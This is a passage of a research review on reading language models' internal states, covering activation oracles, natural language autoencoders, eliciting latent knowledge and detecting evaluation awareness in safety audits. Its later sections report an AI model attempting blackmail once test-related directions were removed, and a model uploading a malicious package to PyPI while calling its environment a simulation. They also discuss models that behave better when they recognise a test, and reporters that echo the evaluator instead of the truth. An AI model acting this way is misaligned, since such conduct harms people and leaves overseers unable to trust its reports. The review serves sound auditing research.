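The verbalizers did no worse when the target had no information about these people. Some of the correct answers in the last two rows must be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers in those experiments. Patchscopes also produces one output per layer and is scored as correct if any of them contains the answer. Correct answers that result from guessing or generous scoring provide no information about the target.

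These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and verbalizers with fairly little training. Karvonen and colleagues built their own shuffled PersonaQA, with 100 people, and tested oracles that had never seen the facts. Oracles for three open models averaged about 14% accuracy, compared with 5% for untrained copies, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles could hardly have got these answers except from the activations, so verbalizers can convey privileged information. But they miss most of it, since the fine-tuned targets correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the same people.

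Privileged information may still add little in everyday use. Bauer and colleagues briefly tried giving a model the full text instead of activations, with the same training as their oracle. It performed about as well as the oracle, but they weren't sure enough of this early result to treat it as strong evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model that had read the full input would probably also score well on all the evaluations they used to track their NLAs' progress.

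### Invented details

Verbalizers also produce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Haiku 4.5 check each claim about the text against the original. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA's output included the false claim that the text mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Most false claims were like this one, wrong in detail but related to the subject. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

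People who read an NLA's descriptions may also treat them as predictions. Bai had Qwen 2.5 7B write stories from prompts such as "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper." A judge model extracted predictions about the story from NLA descriptions of the prompt, leaving out any that only restated the prompt. Of these predictions, 39.2% were wrong. The other 60.8% are hard to interpret without a baseline, since anyone who read the prompt could predict a storm and an old lighthouse.

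An oracle can base its answer on its own prompt. When Bai asked one whether a conversation was a test, it cited the "structured format and specific layer mention". This describes the oracle's prompt, which contains placeholders and a layer number, not the conversation. Oracles with broader training didn't make this mistake.

### Oracles that stop reading a concept

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from the model under investigation can make the oracle worse at finding that model's secret. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then compared three kinds of oracle, trained on activations from the original model, a model hiding a different word, or a model hiding the same word.

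The contrast was clearest for models that gave hints about their words and whose fine-tuning had included nothing else.

| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

For models that had learned to refuse such questions, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

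An oracle fails to report the word hidden by the model it trained on, even when it reads a different model. Given a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on the moon model did the reverse. A plausible explanation is that the first oracle learned to ignore "leaf" because the word was present in nearly all of its training activations but almost never helped it answer a question.

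The information still reached the oracle, since a probe on one of its late layers could identify the hidden word far more often than the 20% expected by chance. Removing the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23 restored more of the word's probability than removing it from other layers. By the definitions used here, the oracle seems to have latent knowledge of a word it fails to report. A tester who gets no useful answer should therefore try an oracle with different training, or a probe, before concluding that the activation lacks the content.

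### How far to trust an oracle's confidence

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when unsure. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a score that indicates whether an oracle's answer is right. They tested four oracles, for models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on 20 secret words. Each oracle answered 6,000 questions per method. Without activations, the oracle's input would be the same for every word, so no method could be right more than 5% of the time.

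In the table, AUC measures how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Each range covers the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Probability of the label "very high" as the oracle's confidence | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
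| Probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Relative probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

The confidence score that an oracle writes is useless for judging whether its answer is right. One oracle wrote "100" on nearly every sample, and another wrote higher scores on average when it was wrong. Agreement among samples is a much better guide. In one example, an oracle reading a model that was hiding the word "blue" gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one, but 75% of its samples agreed on the right answer and only 10% on the wrong one.

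Scoring a list of candidates more than doubled the accuracy of the two weakest oracles. When these oracles answer freely and get it wrong, they usually write something generic, such as "secret" or "password", which takes probability away from the real word. A list removes those generic answers. Multiple choice can give too much away when a tester questions a model directly, but here accuracy without activations was at most 5%, so the list alone can't explain the result. For an open question like the nurse's job, a tester would have to measure this baseline separately. A tester looking for an unknown secret has no list and has to rely on agreement or on the probability of the answer.

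All of these figures come from one kind of secret. Oracles may be better or worse calibrated on questions whose answers aren't single words.

### Finding a state and explaining it

Reconstruction gives NLAs a test that oracles lack, but Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that it tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains it correctly. Suppose an NLA writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the activation, and it may be all the reconstructor needs. The second explains what the activation does. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might not make the reconstruction any worse. The test compares vectors, so an explanation scores better if it moves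 the reconstruction closer to the original, whether or not it is true.

Šekrst and Geld's argument is conceptual, and they ran no experiments. It shows that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation, but not how often NLAs explain activations wrongly. The most relevant data come from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted single claims from descriptions and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. These trends were noisy, and every claim was about the input text, so the experiment didn't test explanations of the model's processing. Šekrst and Geld add that if reconstruction rewarded truth, false claims should have become rarer during training, and they didn't.

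The steering experiments partly answer this objection, since editing "reward" to "penalty" changed what the model did. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the edited state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the edit would have the same effect in all three cases. They recommend reporting identifying claims separately from explanatory ones, and treating the rate of false claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check. In the nurse example, "this passage is about hospital shifts" would be an identifying claim. "The model has concluded that the writer is a nurse and is choosing a payment date to suit her" would be an explanatory claim and would need much more support.

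### Checks before accepting a claim

Suppose an NLA's description of the landlord letter, or an oracle's answer, mentions a nurse. Four checks would show how strong this evidence is.

- **A text-only baseline.** A similar model receives the letter and the same question but no activations. If it also answers "nurse", the verbalizer may have done the inferring. A stricter version, which Bauer and colleagues include in their benchmark, takes activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier text and checks whether the oracle's answers differ.
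- **Agreement across tokens and samples.** A claim deserves more trust if it recurs at several nearby tokens and in repeated samples. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but it kept only 19.4% of the cases. Agreement doesn't protect against a shared bias, because a verbalizer that infers a job from the word "ward" will do so every time.
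- **A second method.** A probe or the J-lens can look for the same content without a verbalizer's habit of filling gaps. Another verbalizer is a weaker check, since it probably has the same general knowledge.
- **An intervention.** The tester changes "nurse" to "teacher" in the description, rebuilds both activations, steers with the difference and sees whether the payment advice changes. A random push of the same size serves as the control.

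The first three checks provide evidence about whether the activation encodes her profession, and the fourth about whether the model uses it. A claim may still be true if the intervention fails, since the rhyme edit failed about half the time even though other evidence supported the plan.

A claim that passes all four checks still shows only that the verbalizer, which is often a copy of the target with extra training, can put the content into words. To find out whether her profession is verbalizable or latent in the target, the tester still has to question the target.

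## Knowledge that may have no human wording

The examples so far involve things that ordinary words describe, such as a job, a secret noun or the length of a line. A model could also rely on a distinction that no human language has a word for. Someone who asked about it might get an honest attempt at an answer and still not learn what the model had encoded. Researchers came to this possibility through the simpler problem of making a model report facts that people can describe but can't check.

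### A vault, a camera and two reporters

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, uses camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the footage still looks fine.

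To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so the information must be somewhere in its internal state. Developers could attach a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They would train the reporter on cases that people understand well enough to label confidently, and hope that it also answers honestly in the rest.

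At least two kinds of reporter would score perfectly in training. A *direct translator* works out and reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond, while a *human simulator* works out and reports what a person who saw the footage would believe.

| Is the diamond still there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is, and the footage shows it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
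| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A convincing fake has replaced it | No | Yes | None that anyone can trust |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which the training data leaves out. If the people who label the data make mistakes, training even favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

Better labels rule out some bad reporters but not all of them. A person who plans the tampering can label it correctly even when onlookers would miss it, which catches a reporter that imitates an onlooker. But a reporter could instead imitate an ideal observer who considers every trick a human could think of. It would match the new labels and still miss a trick based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could teach the labellers more physics, but the predictor might still learn faster than they do. Christiano and colleagues want a method that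 works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible counterexample, without estimating how often training would fail that way.

A model that has learned to simulate a human has the words it needs, since "no" would be a complete answer. Some other method may even get it to state what it knows about the fake, just as the models with secrets revealed them when someone else wrote the opening of their answers.

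### When the model's concepts differ from ours

Direct translation requires something in the predictor that corresponds to "the diamond is in the vault". A system's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when the model's ontology differs from the questioner's.

In a simple example from Christiano and colleagues, a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The predictor has no such categories. For each point in space, it stores what is at that point. Translation is still easy:

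$$\text{location} = r \quad \text{if} \quad \text{content}(x,y,z) = \text{diamond for some } (x,y,z) \text{ in } r$$

Here $r$ is one of the person's three categories. A short program could check every point and give the answer, even though no single part of the predictor stands for "in the vault".

The rule is harder to write if the predictor represents only atoms, because someone has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, and as the same diamond. If a thief replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, people might disagree about whether this was theft even if they knew where every atom was. Christiano and colleagues leave such cases aside and consider only questions with unambiguous answers. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's internal structure doesn't consist of anything a person would recognise as a concept. They think parts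 of large language models might be like this, but don't claim to have shown it.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and add nodes for the model's answer and its reward. They use "latent" to mean hidden from the people asking the questions, whether or not the model can put it into words. Feedback can't depend directly on a variable that the developers don't observe.

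They define an answer about a variable $Y$ as truthful if it matches the actual value. It is honest if it is the value that the model considers most probable given what it has observed, $o$:

$$\text{answer} \in \arg\max_{y}\ \Pr\nolimits_{A}(Y = y \mid o)$$

$\Pr_A$ denotes probabilities according to the model's own picture of the world. A football referee relying on assistants who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make an honest but false call.

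The paper proves that if the observations are enough to determine $Y$, a sufficiently capable model's best guess is always right, so being honest and being truthful are the same. The proof assumes that the model's picture contains the same variables as the world, that the model is never wrong about what it observes, and that every question clearly refers to one variable. It also needs some technical conditions, including that the answer affects nothing except the reward. It relies on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that performs almost optimally under every change to its environment must have learned an almost correct causal picture of that environment.

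Developers could therefore encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, if they could always recognise them. In practice, an evaluator decides which answers earn a reward. Let $D$ be the model's answer and $E$ the evaluator's best guess about $Y$. In simplified form, the model could have learned either of two goals:

$$U_{\text{truth}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D = Y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad U_{\text{evaluator}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D = E\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

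If the evaluator is always right during training, then $E = Y$ in every training case and the same behaviour is best for both goals. The best behaviour differs only in cases that the evaluator would get wrong. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and makes no mistakes on the training set. A model trained on those labels might learn to recognise correct code, or to predict what the engineer would say. To find out which it had learned, we would have to test it on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

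An agent is *robustly capable* if it behaves optimally in every training situation. The impossibility theorem shows that a training strategy that doesn't favor any of these agents over the others can't guarantee an honest one. Even if all the feedback was correct, the strategy may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator's mistakes during training are predictable, every robustly capable agent is dishonest.

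The main theorem relies heavily on the assumption that training is "indifferent", meaning that it may return any agent that performs perfectly. If an agent that predicts the evaluator performs perfectly, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to return such an agent. Real training finds some solutions more easily than others, and developers could base their feedback on the model's activations. The paper's abstract extends the result to any feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour, but the theorem doesn't rule out one that reliably favours honest agents. Nobody knows how to build such a strategy, and Friedl and colleagues don't propose a way.

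The assumption of shared variables matters even more here. Under it, the model already represents the answer in the questioner's terms, so the theorem is about models that report something other than what they believe. Friedl and colleagues say they set aside ontology mismatch, and they ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned a variable that matched nothing in the model's picture of the world.

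### The claim that some content has no translation

Pierucci and colleagues use the term *xeno-representations* for distinctions that match no human concept, and suggest that language models may use some. A fully cooperative model could say which inputs activate such a distinction, what it resembles and what happens when someone alters it, but even a researcher with complete access to the model might not learn what the distinction means.

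An unfamiliar concept can still have a human wording. A centaur, for example, is easy to understand because it combines a human and a horse. Pierucci and colleagues have in mind something more like a point halfway between a model's activation for "love" and its activation for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Such a midpoint exists for any two activations, so it means nothing unless the model uses it consistently. They don't report finding one that a model uses, and they describe their catalogue of possible xeno-representations as hypothetical.

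The formal argument that some knowledge may have no human wording relies on counting. Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so a model has a finite number of possible internal states, $N$. Any set of these states counts as a property, so there are $2^N$ properties, and each can be described by listing its states. But there are fewer than $2^k$ descriptions shorter than $k$ bits, so most properties need descriptions of roughly $N$ bits, which is far too long for any practical use. If there were infinitely many states, there would be more properties than finite descriptions, and some properties would have no description at all.

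Almost all of these properties are arbitrary sets of states that no network computes. Any distinction that a network computes can be described much more briefly by giving the network's weights and specifying which result to read. For a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, that description takes about 16 gigabytes. The counting argument therefore can't show that a trained model uses anything indescribable. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show which properties models use, and that for finite networks the gap is one of description length. It remains an open question whether models use distinctions whose shortest descriptions are still too long or too strange for a person to understand.

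Pierucci and colleagues have a better argument for keeping that question open. Researchers who train a probe have to choose a property and label examples of it, so they can only find properties they have already thought of. Even methods that need no labels are usually judged by whether people can name what they find. Repeatedly finding familiar concepts is therefore weak evidence that models contain nothing else. But it isn't evidence that they do contain something else. The part of an activation that a natural language autoencoder fails to reconstruct isn't evidence of that either, because the description may have left out something ordinary.

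Kottur and colleagues found that agents trained to cooperate can perform almost perfectly while using a code that people struggle to interpret. But an unfamiliar code can express familiar content. For example, Engels and colleagues found that language models do calculations with the days of the week by representing them as a circle, a format few people would have guessed.

Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for internal structures that recur across contexts and have specific effects when researchers alter them, but whose descriptions all remain weak or unstable. The last condition has the same weakness as a failed attempt to question a model, because it depends on how many descriptions people have tried. A structure that meets it may be untranslatable, or people may not have found a good description yet.

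### Coining a word and asking what it means

If a concept has no word, researchers can try to create one. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed this in a 2025 position paper. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The researchers added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. Each training prompt contained a question and a request for a certain kind of answer, with the new word as the adjective. The responses paired with these prompts all had the property that the word was meant to stand for, such as being short or incorrect.

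The researchers then asked the model what the word meant. It had never seen a definition, but its explanations were often recognisable. Its explanation of the word for incorrect answers was that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

To check that an explanation wasn't invented, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the effect it reproduced:

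$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{training}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $s$ is the average score with the prompt being tested, $s_{\text{base}}$ is the score of the model's ordinary answers, and $s_{\text{training}}$ is the score of the training examples. For single-sentence answers, the score is the number of sentences, which averaged 42.9 in ordinary answers and 1.2 in the training examples.

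| Property of the answers | New word | Long explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Incorrect | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long explanations did nearly as well as the words themselves, but Gemma didn't write them alone. It answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the answers into an instruction. Gemini may sometimes have picked up the property from the style of the answers rather than their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", which Gemma may have overused in its answers.

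An explanation can also match a score without matching the meaning. The explanation for incorrect answers is an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters, or to be unhelpful. The answers it produced scored higher for incorrectness than the examples it was supposed to describe.

An explanation can even pass the check without meaning anything to a person. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the learned word for single-sentence answers, its list included "lack". Requesting "a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, although the word had looked like a mistake. It also reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the project, "lack"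 captured the learned word's terse tone better than an explicit request for a single sentence did. To find out whether an explanation helps people, someone would have to give it to human readers and see whether they can pick out the answers that fit.

In these tests, the researchers already had an English description of every property they taught. The most unusual property was in a separate experiment, where the new word stood for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The property is easy to define, but few people could recognise it by reading an answer. The experiment tested whether the word could control the answers, but not whether the model that learned the word could explain it. The blog post says that nobody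 yet knows when this kind of self-explanation works, and suggests that it may be less likely to work for properties that aren't closely tied to particular words.

### Teaching chess concepts by example

People can also learn a machine's concept without having a word for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). AlphaZero searches many possible continuations before each move. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that distinguished the continuations it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept a direction only if positions that illustrated it helped another network learn to play similar positions and the direction was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

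In one position, White's queen and rooks aim at a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back so the pieces can regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this move roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. They say such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying, so they taught them through examples.

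Four chess grandmasters attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that the players' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each player attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles per round. Together they solved 13 of 52 before studying AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 52 afterwards. The second set may have been easier. All four players saw AlphaZero's moves, so the study can't show how much they would have improved through practice alone.

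The AlphaZero experiment suggests that people can learn from a machine's concept even when they have no good name for it. But the researchers had selected concepts that were easy to teach. The test with another network eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and nobody knows whether those were noise or included concepts too strange for people to learn. The experiment also doesn't show what a language model could put into words, because AlphaZero isn't a language model and can't report anything.

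### Three ways to lack words

A suitable word may exist even though the model can't produce it, as in the version of the landlord example where the model never answers "nurse". Researchers have good evidence of this for the prompts they tried. For example, a probe ranked some facts first that the model never produced in 1,000 attempts, and GPT-3 could follow some rules that it couldn't state.

In other cases, no single word exists but people could create one. For example, a model might group together all writers who apologise before asking for something they are owed. English has no common word for this, but a phrase can describe it. Hewitt and colleagues have shown that a language model can learn such a new word and often explain it. The chess study suggests that people can learn unfamiliar concepts. But nobody seems to have found such a concept in a language model, had the model explain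 it and shown that people then understand it.

A real network's weights are a finite description of everything it computes, so a finite description always exists. Some models may still encode things that no description a person could understand would capture, but no one has demonstrated a case. For good evidence, researchers would need to identify a structure that a model demonstrably uses and show that long explanations, new words and teaching by example all fail to convey it to people, although the same methods work for known concepts of similar complexity. Even then, someone might later find a description that works.

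## What the level of knowledge changes in a safety audit

Before releasing a model, developers put it in simulated situations where it could do harm, for example by blackmailing someone, and record what it does. The results predict real behaviour only if the model would act the same way in a real situation. A model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness". How an auditor can detect this awareness depends on whether the model states it, could state it if asked, or encodes it but cannot say it.

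### What the model says about being tested

Auditors usually have a second model read the reasoning text and count how often the text mentions a test. This count can fall even as models recognize tests more often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated 11.0% of the time, and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 2.3% of the time. When the institute asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified the evaluation 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time.

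An auditor who read only the reasoning would have thought that awareness had dropped by about four fifths. Opus 4.6 did not say much of what it could recognise, but could have said it if asked. However, asking may have prompted some of that recognition, just as a model may infer the nurse's job only when asked about it. An auditor needs to know what the model recognised while it was deciding how to act.

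### Unstated recognition in the activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure this with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a grader model read the NLA's description of each one. They counted a response as test-aware if any of its 50 descriptions indicated that Opus thought it was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

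By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% on real conversations from claude.ai. It was 4% on internal coding sessions, or two of 50, and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations.

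The contrast between tests and real use is more informative than the percentages themselves. If each token had an independent chance $f$ of a description that counts as aware, the share of responses that count would be

$$1-(1-f)^{50}$$

With $f$ at only 0.6%, this is 26%. The calculation assumes that neighbouring tokens are independent, which they aren't, but it shows how much the figure depends on the number of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and advise using the measure only for comparisons. On SWE-bench, some descriptions included the benchmark's name, but a model may recognise the problems without suspecting that anyone is testing its honesty.

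The measure can also miss recognition that the model states openly. On a blackmail test, it gave a lower rate than counting the model's own statements did. The 50 sampled tokens were a small part of responses thousands of tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to a statement of awareness didn't mention that awareness.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model thinks it is in a test, so the researchers changed things that should affect whether it does. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look like ordinary use. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were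 small enough to be noise.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* repeats these checks with the J-lens, which lists words the model is disposed to say. The J-lens score is the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus that of a hundred unrelated words. The realistic rewrites lowered this score on all eleven evaluations, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. But only ten of the 16 evaluations scored above ordinary claude.ai conversations. The score distinguished positions that the NLA method had flagged from other positions, with an AUC of 0.85. This shows that the two methods agree, but both could still be wrong.

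### What happened when researchers removed the recognition

None of this shows that recognition changes what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether it does in a blackmail scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read them, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "scandal", then "threat" and "survival". Early in the prompt, it also listed "fake" and "fictional".

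The researchers chose 28 such tokens, including "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", and removed their directions from the activations at every token, in the layers where the lens works. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal.

| | Unaltered model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
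| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If removing these directions had made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 blackmail attempts occurring in the altered runs would be about one in 10,000. This is good evidence that the directions help prevent blackmail in this scenario. An auditor who saw only the 180 clean runs would have missed a tendency that a small internal change could bring out.

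The altered model still declined in 167 of 180 runs, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on suspecting a test. The 7% rate is not an estimate of how often Sonnet would blackmail someone in reality, since it comes from a damaged model in an artificial scenario. The removed directions may also have other uses. For example, a model could need "hypoth" or "experiment" to think through consequences. The comparison was with an unaltered model, and removing 28 unrelated word directions instead would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in general.

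The unaltered model also stated its suspicion in most runs, so the recognition was mostly expressed knowledge. The result shows that reportable recognition can affect behaviour, but it doesn't show whether *unstated* recognition does. Evidence from other models is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or deleting statements of awareness changed how often models took covert actions, and another, on open-weight reasoning models, in which doing so had at most small effects on their answers.

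### Comparing a readout with a plain question

A model can also say that it is in a test when it isn't. In a 2026 hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation. Anthropic at first thought the model believed this, but after a longer investigation decided that the company had relied too much on what the model wrote.

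The investigators tried several ways of finding out what the model had recognised:

- **Showing it the evidence separately.** New instances of Mythos 5 saw each tool output without the earlier transcript and judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the incident, the model's reasoning clearly did so for about 1% of its actions.
- **Asking during the task.** The investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Just after it had decided to upload the package, it acknowledged this up to 88% of the time. By the time it published the package, the rate was near zero. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that the question was a private note (27%, compared with 13%).
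- **Changing the evidence.** At one decision point, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using that route.
- **Reading its activations.** NLAs and the template lens, which compares an activation with the average one before a given word, weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

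The model could evidently recognise signs that a system was real, and it sometimes reported the risk when asked. It is less clear whether the model recognised those signs when it acted. Editing the evidence gave the most useful result: what the model said about whether the system was real had little influence on its next action until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic says it trusts the model's reasoning text and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

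Auditors should compare an interpretability method with simply asking the model, for the same reason they compare a probe with a classifier that sees only the text. If asking produces the same information, the model can verbalize it and the method has added little. In the experiments with secret-keeping models, writing the opening words of the model's answer for it worked better than every method of reading activations for two of the three secrets.

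Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons why questioning a model can't replace a readout. The model may draw a new conclusion from the full transcript when asked, and a deceptive model may lie. They expect an NLA to have less room for new conclusions because it receives only one activation. But verbalizers also infer things that the target model never did, so this advantage needs testing. A readout is worth the extra work when it is right and the model's answers to several wordings of the question are wrong. To find such cases, researchers need a model for which they can check what it recognized.

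### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing fictional models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning while still adding the symbol to its answers. The presence or absence of the symbol then shows whether the model took each prompt to be an evaluation, even when its reasoning gives no sign of this.

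When the prompt identified the model as one of these fictional models, it added the symbol to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and to 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Adding a line saying that this was an evaluation raised the HarmBench rate to 94.3%. A line saying that it wasn't an evaluation brought the rate below 1% on every set of prompts tested. Whether the model adds the symbol therefore depends on what it has been led to think about its situation, not only on the format of the question.

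The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations that came before it. They tested ten probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens output, and an activation oracle, which answers questions about an activation. They built every method on the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. The table gives AUCs for the best version of each, using activations from just before the model began its reasoning.

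| Method | Real user conversations | Reasoning problems | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| J-lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

EvalAwareBench and Triggers are sets of prompts for studying evaluation awareness. On Triggers, no method did detectably better than guessing. Even these figures overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers picked the best version of each method after seeing the results. The reasoning problems are also a poor test because their prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

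Some of the failure may come from the label. The symbol correlated with the cues that lead the original model to say "this is a test question" (0.42), but not with the cues that lead it to suspect that someone is testing its intentions (−0.09). A readout designed to detect suspicion would then be measuring the wrong thing. The model may also have recognised the test only once it began to reason, though scores from later in the reasoning were mostly no better. The study didn't test NLAs or score a plain follow-up question against the same label.

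These results are compatible with those for Opus 4.6, where the measures moved in the expected direction on average. An average is enough to decide which of two versions of a test looks more realistic. But an auditor who wants to discard the individual runs in which a model recognized that it was being tested needs a measure that works reliably on single prompts, and none of these did.

### Finding a hidden aim

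An auditor may also want to know whether training has given a model an aim that it conceals. Researchers study this with model organisms, models that they train to have a known hidden trait. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to two of them.

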